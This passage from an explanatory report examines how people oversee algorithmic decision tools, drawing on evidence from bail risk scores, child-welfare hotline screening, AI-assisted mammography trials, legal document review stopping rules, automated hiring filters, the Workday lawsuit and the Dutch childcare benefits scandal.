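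The Dane County trial randomised by case whether the judge saw a score. Raji and Liu object that a judge who sees scores in only half the cases may largely ignore them, to treat all defendants consistently. In one version of their model, the judge follows the software only if scores appear in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half the cases will find no effect, although a full rollout might change many decisions. In their model, judges can also respond less if the software gives too many high-risk warnings or makes visible mistakes.

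Researchers could detect such effects by giving different judges the score in different shares of their cases, but the early Dane County data came from a single judge and so couldn't reveal them. That judge did move towards the recommendations, so the judge wasn't ignoring them completely. Raji and Liu use models and simulations to show how the trial could have misjudged the effect of a full rollout, but they don't establish that it did.

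### Judges who use the same score differently

A trial with one judge also can't show how much judges differ. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reports that Albright's earlier study of bail in Kentucky found two patterns after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns in judges' decisions widened the racial gap in detention.

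Stevenson and Doleac studied risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). The scores changed judges' sentences, but public safety didn't detectably improve and incarceration didn't fall. In an earlier version, they reported that high-scoring defendants received longer sentences and low-scoring ones shorter sentences, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A trial of a few months could therefore overstate a tool's lasting influence.

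The judges were also systematically lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. This is an error if the only goal is to predict crime, but a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same act, and a risk score does not measure blame. Researchers who count every departure from the score as a mistake would miss this reason for having a human judge.

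Bushway and colleagues (2012) studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. By contrast, the AI label made the Greek teachers described earlier worse at correcting marks that were too harsh. Whether people are more likely to correct advice that is too harsh or too lenient may therefore depend on the job.

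### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records on matters such as earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. It predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the higher of the two predictions as a score from 1 to 20. A removal score of 18 or more brings up a "mandatory" flag, but a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

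The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values, so the tool had displayed wrong scores for some families. For example, a parent's earlier case might have been missing from the calculation even though workers could still find it in the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones to see whether workers had followed the errors.

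Workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The later version of the study found signs that wrong flags led to unnecessary investigations, but it included only 41 wrongly flagged cases, too few to be sure.

The evidence is more encouraging for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. There is some evidence that these choices were sound, because the agency later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Among cases that should have had a flag, the investigation rate was also about the same whatever score workers saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

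A worker could get the same result by ignoring the tool and listening only to the caller, but workers did respond to the tool overall. Among cases whose recalculated scores qualified for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the share of all cases investigated stayed around 45%. Workers seem to have used the scores without relying on them completely.

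The fault didn't affect cases at random, so this is a less reliable natural experiment than it first appears. Cases whose scores were too low may also have been more serious in ways that were obvious from the call. The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it could have been right. The 57% isn't an error rate either, because some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed an investigation.

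Fogliato and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with the choices the tool would have made by itself if it had selected the same number of cases. Workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. The tool alone would have selected 66% and 51%, a larger gap.

### Why the hotline differs from the laboratory

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted many planted errors. But most of the wrong hotline scores were close to the correct ones, so following them often did little harm. The hotline workers were also making decisions about real children, while the radiologists knew they were in a study.

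The two groups also had different information. The radiologists and the supposed AI judged the same image. The hotline workers had the caller's account, which wasn't part of the score, and could open the records that the tool had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having this access, and the time to use it, helped. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the records themselves. It is unclear whether people who had always worked with the score would do as well.

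The tool displayed a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had also listed the facts behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

### A trial with better results

The Allegheny study can't show whether the tool protected children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports to investigate, and one member typically looked up the family's history. After hearing the new allegation, the team could see a risk score for some households, chosen at random. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and didn't use the new allegation.

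Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader measure combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, but the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers could compare all the children because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. Investigators' records would have covered only the families they visited.

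The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to facts it didn't include, such as whether a family's circumstances had changed. They didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. The gains came mainly from complex cases, including ones where the team had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, though the trial didn't test this directly.

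The trial also gives a reason to care about cases that people turn away. Grimon and Mills calculated from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Those reports were wrongly screened out at a stage where a person could read the file.

### Independent information and time to use it

In all three counties, judges or child-welfare staff had information that the risk score left out, so they could compare its advice with separate evidence. Judges in Dane County had the police account, staff in Allegheny had the phone call, and staff in Colorado had the new allegation. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which a patient's history improved radiologists' accuracy but the AI's predictions didn't.

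Independent information gives people the means to correct a machine, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. The Dane County judge had such information, yet adding a score that was probably weak didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions. People may also use their discretion badly. In Kentucky, judges' freedom to depart from the recommendations widened a racial gap.

The evidence about time is weaker, because none of these studies measured how long people spent checking the scores or compared people who were rushed with people who weren't. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but they shared the work of looking up records. An agency that gave the same task to one person might need to allow more time for that person to check as much.

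Research from American courts and child-protection agencies therefore makes the condition plausible but doesn't prove it. No study randomly varied the information or time people had. The people making the decisions were public officials with relevant experience, and the advice was mostly a number or a short recommendation, which may be easier to resist than a fluent summary from a language model. Researchers could test the condition by adding wrong scores to old hotline calls and varying which records workers can open and how many calls they must handle per hour. This would put no family at risk, but workers might behave differently if they knew the calls were old.

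An employer could have the manager read the 10 shortlisted applicants' full CVs and call their referees before looking at any score. This would meet the condition for those 10 applicants, but not for the other 490.

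## How missed cases are counted in cancer screening and document review

An employer seldom learns anything about the 490 applicants its software rejected. Breast-screening programmes and law firms also use software to decide which cases get less human attention, but they can estimate how much it missed. A missed tumour often causes symptoms later, and a discarded document stays in the archive, where someone can still read it.

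### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend nearly all of this effort on healthy women.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers without AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

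To count missed cancers, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors find these cancers regardless of the software's assessment of the scan, so counting them largely solves the selective labels problem. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

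| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the researchers' preset standard, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They could not show a decrease, although AusDoc reported one in its headline. With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

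Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra detections rather than from a drop in missed cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. So screening found about 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later round, and some might never have caused harm. The second possibility is less worrying because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue.

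Counting interval cancers is an imperfect measure too. Some start growing after the scan, so they weren't missed, and some missed tumours take longer than two years to appear. But studies that leave interval cancers out can be much more misleading. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews six studies that measured how often AI misreads mammograms. Two of them counted only the cancers that screening had found, so a woman whose tumour was overlooked by both the radiologists and the AI was recorded as correctly cleared.

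### The "normal" label and the safety net in PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

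The software labelled 56.7% of all scans "normal" in the list of scans waiting to be read. It also classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, but did not show this to the radiologists at first. If a radiologist judged one of these scans unremarkable, a safety-net alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software provided no assessment of the remaining scans.

The AI group contained 260,739 women, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other alerts, and nobody will know whether they were right until the researchers have followed the women for two or three years.

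After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while call-backs were about equally common, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doctors may treat unnecessarily. The study has not yet reported interval cancers.

The adjustment matters because radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read the "normal" scans in it, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put healthier women in the AI group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and gave the most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group. MASAI avoids this problem through random assignment, but PRAIM included more women and was closer to everyday work.

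Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on scans without a label. In the AI group, they still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 "normal" scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, the software labelled 107,164 scans "normal", but the radiologists' usual viewer didn't show the labels. Radiologists found 25 cancers among those scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers.

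A reassuring label may therefore have made the radiologists less watchful, as wrong advice did in the mammogram experiment. But the numbers are small and the groups were not randomized, so this is only a warning sign. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label could also use automation bias to discourage needless call-backs.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Every scan had at least one reader in MASAI and two in PRAIM. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial with 700,000 women in which the software replaces only the second reader, so one radiologist still reads each scan and can notice a tumour that the software rates as low risk. If the software clears a scan by itself, it becomes a filter, and nobody looks at the image unless the woman falls ill or returns for the next screening round.

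Eisemann and colleagues used their data to simulate screening in which no radiologist read the scans that the AI labeled "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Compared with the control group, detection would have been 16.7% higher (it was 17.6% higher in the actual study) and call-backs 15% lower. The simulation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the "normal" scans, but it can't account for any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

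The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to a real test. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, software cleared 19,917 low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with AI support.

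| | Two readers for all | Software clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The rise in call-backs exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. The ordinary readers found 11 cancers among the cleared scans, about one in every 1,800. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

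All the women in the trial also had the ordinary double reading, so none of them faced the full risk of automatic clearing. This also means researchers can't use cancers found later to judge how the automatic strategy would have performed alone.

The overlap between the two strategies gives a rough estimate of how many cancers both missed. The ordinary readers found 174 of the 228 cancers that the AI strategy found, or 76.3%. If they also found 76.3% of all cancers, the 198 they found would imply a total of about 259. The two strategies together found 252, so both would have missed about seven.

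This calculation assumes that cancers missed by one strategy are no harder than average for the other to detect. That is unlikely, because a faint tumour is hard to see under either strategy. At MASAI's interval cancer rates, a group of this size would have about 50 cancers diagnosed after a normal result. Some of those would be new growths, and Swedish rates may not apply in Spain, but the gap between 7 and 50 is a reason to wait and count the cancers that later cause symptoms before concluding that a filter misses few.

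Other evidence on automatic clearing comes mainly from old scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the share of scans cleared automatically ranged from 20% to 70%.

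The Berlin company Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, nevertheless received European certification in 2026 for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested a different way of using the software. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt automatic clearing immediately, and national guidelines may forbid it.

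Vara's monitoring system tracks equipment, detection and call-back rates at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if they leave set limits. This should catch a sudden breakdown, but a small rise in missed cancers would be harder to see. A site that screens 20,000 women a year might find 120 cancers, and chance would commonly move that number up or down by about 11. If the software began to miss five more cancers a year, the drop in the detection rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

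### Recall and the elusion test

Unlike cancer screeners, lawyers can count the documents they missed without waiting for symptoms. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search a huge archive for every document relevant to the case. To speed this up, technology-assisted review uses software that learns from documents lawyers have marked as relevant or irrelevant and predicts which others are relevant. The lawyers then read those.

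*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of technology-assisted document review. In a two-phase review, the lawyers finish training the software, which then selects a subset of documents for them to read. In a one-phase review, they read from the top of a ranking that the software updates as they go, until they decide to stop. Stopping turns the ranking into a filter, because the remaining documents go unread.

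Two measures describe what a review missed:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

elusion rate = relevant documents discarded / all documents discarded.

(In breast screening, "recall" has an unrelated meaning, which is calling a woman back for tests.)

To estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, people read a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose a review discards 9,000 documents, and lawyers read a random 300 of them and find nothing relevant. If the elusion rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The lawyers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the discarded documents are relevant. When a sample contains nothing relevant, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

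One per cent of 9,000 is 90 documents. If the review found 200 relevant documents, recall could be as low as 200 / (200 + 90), or 69%. The review could therefore have missed nearly a third of the relevant documents even though the test found no errors.

The same elusion rate can go with very different levels of recall, depending on how many relevant documents the review found.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents among the 9,000 discarded | Elusion rate | Recall |
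|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 1% | 92% |
| 200 | 90 | 1% | 69% |
| 90 | 90 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 1% | 10% |

Elusion, the share of discarded items that are relevant, is low whenever relevant items are rare, even if the filter is useless. A program that cleared half of all mammograms at random would be right about more than 99% of the cleared women but would miss about half of the cancers. A vendor that advertises a low elusion rate should therefore also report how many relevant items the full set contained.

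To show that recall is at least 90% in the example, the lawyers would have to show that at most 22 of the 9,000 documents are relevant. This takes a sample of about 1,200 with nothing relevant in it. For a time, many lawyers used a standard sample of 2,399, which estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation". In an archive with a million discarded documents, 2 percentage points is 20,000 documents. Even if the sample contained nothing relevant, up to about 1,250 of the discarded documents could still be relevant.

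These calculations also assume that the people reading the sample judge it correctly. A lawyer who doesn't recognise a code name for a secret price agreement will count a crucial email as irrelevant. The elusion rate also gives that email the same weight as a routine invoice.

### When to stop reading

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, have the same problem. A search may return 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. If software ranks the abstracts, the reviewers have to decide when to stop reading.

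| Rule | Reading stops | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | After a number of training rounds chosen in advance | Takes no account of how many relevant studies remain |
| Falling yield | When new batches contain few relevant studies | An unusual group of studies may lie further down |
| "2399" | After 2,399 abstracts plus 1.2 for each relevant one found | Gives no guarantee about recall |
| Repeated estimate | The first time a random sample suggests that recall has reached the target | Stops too early on average |
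| Confidence bound | When the review has found enough of a random sample of relevant studies | Somebody has to build the sample |

One advantage of fixed rounds is that reviewers know in advance how much work to expect. In the example, the "2399" rule would stop after 2,639 abstracts if the review had found all 200 relevant studies, and only 60 abstracts earlier if it had found 150.

Repeatedly estimating the share of relevant studies found is less rigorous than it looks, because reviewers stop the first time the estimate reaches their target, which is often when it is too high by chance. Suppose they want to find half of all relevant studies. They read a random sample of abstracts in advance, identify 10 relevant ones, and stop when they have come across five of these in the ranked list. Lewis and colleagues show that, on average, they will have found only about 45% of the relevant studies.

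Lewis and colleagues correct this by treating the stopping point as uncertain. In a simple case of their method, reviewers identify 14 relevant studies at random, then read down the ranking until they have reached all 14. Recall would be below 80% only if all 14 were among the first 80% of relevant studies in the ranking. The chance of that is at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so the reviewers can be at least 95% confident of 80% recall.

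However, the last of the 14 may be far down the list. On average, the reviewers would reach 93% recall when they needed only 80%, and finding the last few studies can take a lot of reading. With a sample of 100 relevant studies, they could stop after finding 87 of them, with an average recall of 86%. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios.

It still requires too much reading for small collections. If 2% of abstracts are relevant, reviewers must read about 700 to find 14 relevant ones and about 5,000 to find 100. Those 5,000 are half of the 10,000 abstracts in the example, but would be only 0.5% of a million.

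The choice of rule can have legal consequences. Lewis and colleagues mention that courts have punished parties for missing their stated targets, and that the US Department of Justice antitrust division's model agreement covers only two-phase reviews. They attribute such restrictions to the lack of valid guarantees for stopping a one-phase review.

### Auditing a filter for job applicants

Missed cases are harder for an employer to count than for a law firm. A reviewer can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, but an audit of rejected CVs shows only how many of the applicants a recruiter would have shortlisted.

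The table compares four methods for one vacancy with 490 rejected applicants, at the hurried recruiter's pace of 31 seconds per file.

| Method | Human work |
|---|---|
| Recruiters read 10 rejected files chosen at random | About 5 minutes |
| One rejected applicant, chosen at random, joins the shortlist | One more file for the manager, and perhaps an interview |
| A second program screens all 490, and recruiters read the files it would have passed | A few minutes for 10 files, plus the cost of the program |
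| A recruiter confirms every rejection | A little over 4 hours |

Ten rejected files from a single vacancy reveal almost nothing about how many good applicants the filter missed, but an employer can combine vacancies. After 30 vacancies, recruiters would have read 300 rejected files in a total of less than three hours. If none of those applicants deserved a place on the shortlist, the share of good applicants among all those rejected would be at most about 1%, as with the discarded documents. That could still mean five good applicants rejected per vacancy. Even if all 10 people on each shortlist deserved their places, the filter's recall could be as low as 67% (10 of 15 good applicants).

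Unfair treatment of one group is harder to detect. If 20 of the 300 files belong to people with foreign qualifications and none of the 20 is good enough, the filter could still be wrong about 14% of that group. The employer would need to sample more files from that group. It should also mix in some files the filter passed, so that the recruiters don't know which applicants the filter rejected.

For an employer, the closest equivalent to waiting for interval cancers is to add a randomly chosen rejected applicant to each shortlist of ten. The manager interviews all eleven without knowing which one was added, and the employer sees how that applicant does. But useful cases are rare. If one rejected applicant in 100 is good, the employer will need about 100 vacancies to meet one. It can choose more often from applicants just below the cut-off, as long as it records each person's chance of selection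 and corrects for it when estimating how many good applicants were missed. If the shortlist grows by one place, no other applicant loses an interview.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which British researchers used AI as a second filter after radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior radiologists reviewed it. The main drawback is that this extra review takes up senior radiologists' time.

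A second filter helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. Two hiring programs trained on an employer's past hires will probably reject the same unusual applicants, so their agreement will be falsely reassuring. A program that tests for skills, or a recruiter who searches the rejected files by keyword, would be less likely to repeat the first program's mistakes.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's rejected proposals

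The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has people confirm every rejection. Its health research programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in 15 to 20. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation filters applications before expert review. Three language models, trained on earlier proposals and their scores, each classify the text. If all three place a proposal in the lowest class, two experienced reviewers look at it. Either can restore it by expressing a reasonable doubt.

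The foundation first ran the system in secret alongside its 2022 competition. All 546 eligible proposals still went through the normal process, so the foundation could later check what the filter would have lost. The models agreed on removing 116 proposals. The reviewers would have restored 30 of these and removed the other 86, including one that the foundation funded. If the foundation funded roughly 30 proposals that year, the filter and its human check would have lost about one winner in 30.

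The reviewers also looked at 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and wanted to discard one that later won funding. Both of these winners were unlike the projects that usually succeed. A hidden run like this gives the employer the most complete count of wrongful exclusions, but it requires one more round of the old process. The count still measures agreement with the old selectors, who may have had the same blind spots.

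In live use the next year, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Reviewers restored 35 and removed 63. One of the 35 reached the interviews but didn't get a grant. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in another round, reviewers restored 46 of 122 flagged proposals. So reviewers sometimes overrule the software, although restoring so many proposals also reduces the work saved. In the first live round, the foundation needed 196 brief readings to avoid 63 full reviews, and many of its evaluators doubted that this was worthwhile. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening.

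The reviewers also worried that knowing the software's decision would bias them. The foundation decided to keep telling them, because otherwise they would have to assess each proposal in full. It instead reminds them that wrongly restoring a weak proposal is a much less serious mistake than wrongly removing a good one. Applicants can't appeal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider a major concern.

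Expert reviewers haven't scored the removed proposals since the system went live, so the foundation can't repeat the 2022 comparison on them. It also plans to retrain the models each year, using the removed proposals as examples of weak ones. If the filter and both reviewers wrongly remove an unusual proposal, the models will learn to reject others like it. Sending a small random sample of the removed proposals to expert review would give the foundation some true scores to train on.

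Confirming each rejection is practical for the foundation because its software flags only about a fifth of the proposals. The employer's software rejects 98% of applicants, so confirming every rejection would cancel almost all of the saving. Like the foundation, the employer could use its software to remove only the weakest 100 applicants and have recruiters read the other 400.

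## Case records from hiring, welfare checks and military targeting

The "la Caixa" Foundation published what its filter had removed. Few organisations do this, so outsiders mostly rely on court filings, official inquiries, audits and journalists to learn how working systems divide decisions between people and machines. These records describe real arrangements that experiments can only imitate, though people with a stake in the outcome supplied much of the information.

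### A recruitment tool with three possible roles

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) assessed an AI recruitment tool for a Swedish municipality before the municipality started using it. They interviewed staff and mapped both the existing process for hiring senior employees and the vendor's software.

In the existing process, recruiters and the hiring manager separately score each CV from 1 to 4 against a written profile of the job, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants take a personality test and have an interview, a recruiter checks their references, and the hiring manager chooses whom to hire. Nobody has to document the first scores, and nobody formally records why the group shortlisted one applicant over another. A rejected applicant who asked why might not get a good answer, even though people made the decision.

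The software interviews applicants by chat and, by design, ignores their CVs. It first removes anyone who does not meet a hard requirement. Rules and language models then score the answers, and the software ranks the applicants. The vendor and the municipality together write an interview template that determines the questions, the scoring models and their weights. Municipal staff therefore greatly influence the result before anyone applies.

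Brännström and colleagues compared three ways to connect the software to the existing process.

| Design | Who scores applicants | Who makes the shortlist | Whom municipal staff never assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Recruiters and the manager | Recruiters and the manager | Applicants who fail a hard requirement |
| Assessment | The software | Recruiters and the manager, using its ranking | Applicants who fail a hard requirement |
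| Full | The software | The software, by a cut-off in its ranking | Applicants who fail a hard requirement or fall below the cut-off |

In the full design, the manager makes a real choice, but only among people above the cut-off. In the assessment design, the people at the meeting can still select the applicant ranked last. But they no longer arrive with their own opinions of each applicant, and they have to open the detailed scores if they want to depart from the ranking, whereas accepting it takes no effort. Brännström and colleagues expect this to encourage automation bias. They inferred this from the structure of the process and didn't observe any meetings.

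The software is identical in all three designs, but the number of good applicants the staff would never see depends on where in the process the municipality uses it. The vendor's accuracy or fairness tests therefore can't measure that number.

The map also showed that the vendor's staff score a minority of applicants by hand. Recruiters can't tell from their screens, where these results look the same as the automatic ones. Human scorers take an applicant's earlier answers into account, whereas the software scores each answer separately. Two applicants with equal totals may therefore have been held to different standards, and a recruiter who adjusts for how the software scores will sometimes be adjusting a score that a person gave.

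### Screeners who stop reading

A human screener can also exclude applicants without reading their applications. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) describes how staff at a large European company chose whom to consider further. The company had ruled out full automation because the task was sensitive and needed human oversight. Screeners chose how to sort the applicants, for example by last name, and aimed to spend one minute on each. Some read every application, while others stopped once they had enough people who met the basic requirements.

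Suppose 50 of the 500 applicants in the hiring example are suitable, and a screener reads in alphabetical order until he or she has found 10 of them. On average, the screener will stop after about 98 applications. The other 40 suitable applicants lose their chance because of their surnames. A cut-off in a software ranking could improve on this if the ranking reflects how good the applicants are. In simulations by Alvarez and colleagues, stopping early gave nearly the same result as reading everything when the order was even moderately related to quality.

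Reading every application doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Alvarez and colleagues cite a study of college admissions in which an applicant did better after a run of weak applicants than after strong ones. They also simulated screeners who tire. In one version, each additional file lowers the screener's average score, until the last of 120 applicants loses about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With such screeners, the company could meet a quota for women and still treat two equally good women differently because one came later. The researchers chose the size of this effect rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what strong fatigue would do but can't tell us how tired the company's screeners were.

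### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit about automated screening is Derek Mobley's case against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

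Judge Rita Lin wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that job rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had made the decisions. A court considering whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not find that software had actually made them. A simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, could also produce a rejection at night.

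Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it only sells software. Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly removes everyone who attended a historically Black college. If the employers didn't know and the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

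The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advertisement and shows employers a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says that employers can switch the feature off or ignore it, and that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. Judge Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

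Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software reject people? | It scores and ranks applicants and rejects some automatically | Employers decide whom to reject | Undecided, but plausible enough for the case to continue |
| Does it disadvantage older applicants? | Yes | The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data don't include it | Undecided |
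| Can the vendor be liable? | Yes, as the employers' agent | It made none of the decisions | Yes, if employers delegated hiring functions to it |
| Can applicants sue together? | Yes, nationwide | Employers set the software up differently, and there is no evidence that it scored most of those who joined | Provisionally yes for the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined |

Lin will hear arguments on the last question on 9 March 2027. According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that disadvantage one group even if nobody intended it (disparate impact). In June 2026, the court let one plaintiff argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. The court dismissed a new claim about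 Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

According to Workday's new filings, applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the argument that a long run of rejections must come from AI, but it doesn't show whether the feature disadvantages older people. If every employer rejects 490 of 500 applicants, nearly everyone will report a rejection whatever software the employer uses. To find out whether age matters, the court would need the ages of the applicants who got through at both kinds of employer.

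### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike a hiring filter, which mainly harms the people it leaves out, a fraud check mainly harms the people it selects. In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores but received no information about why those scores were high.

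One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials did not know why an applicant had been flagged, so they could only search the file for something wrong. If they had known the reason, they might have objected to it.

The authority treated small faults harshly. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the Dutch parliament's 2020 inquiry report, described parents who had to repay the whole benefit because a document was missing or because they hadn't paid all of their share of the childcare costs. Treating small faults this seriously could make a poor risk model look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of all families have a small fault in their paperwork. If the model flags 1,000 families at random, officials will find faults in about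 300 of them and may conclude that the flags work. They won't discover that faults are just as common among the other families unless they also check some that the model didn't flag.

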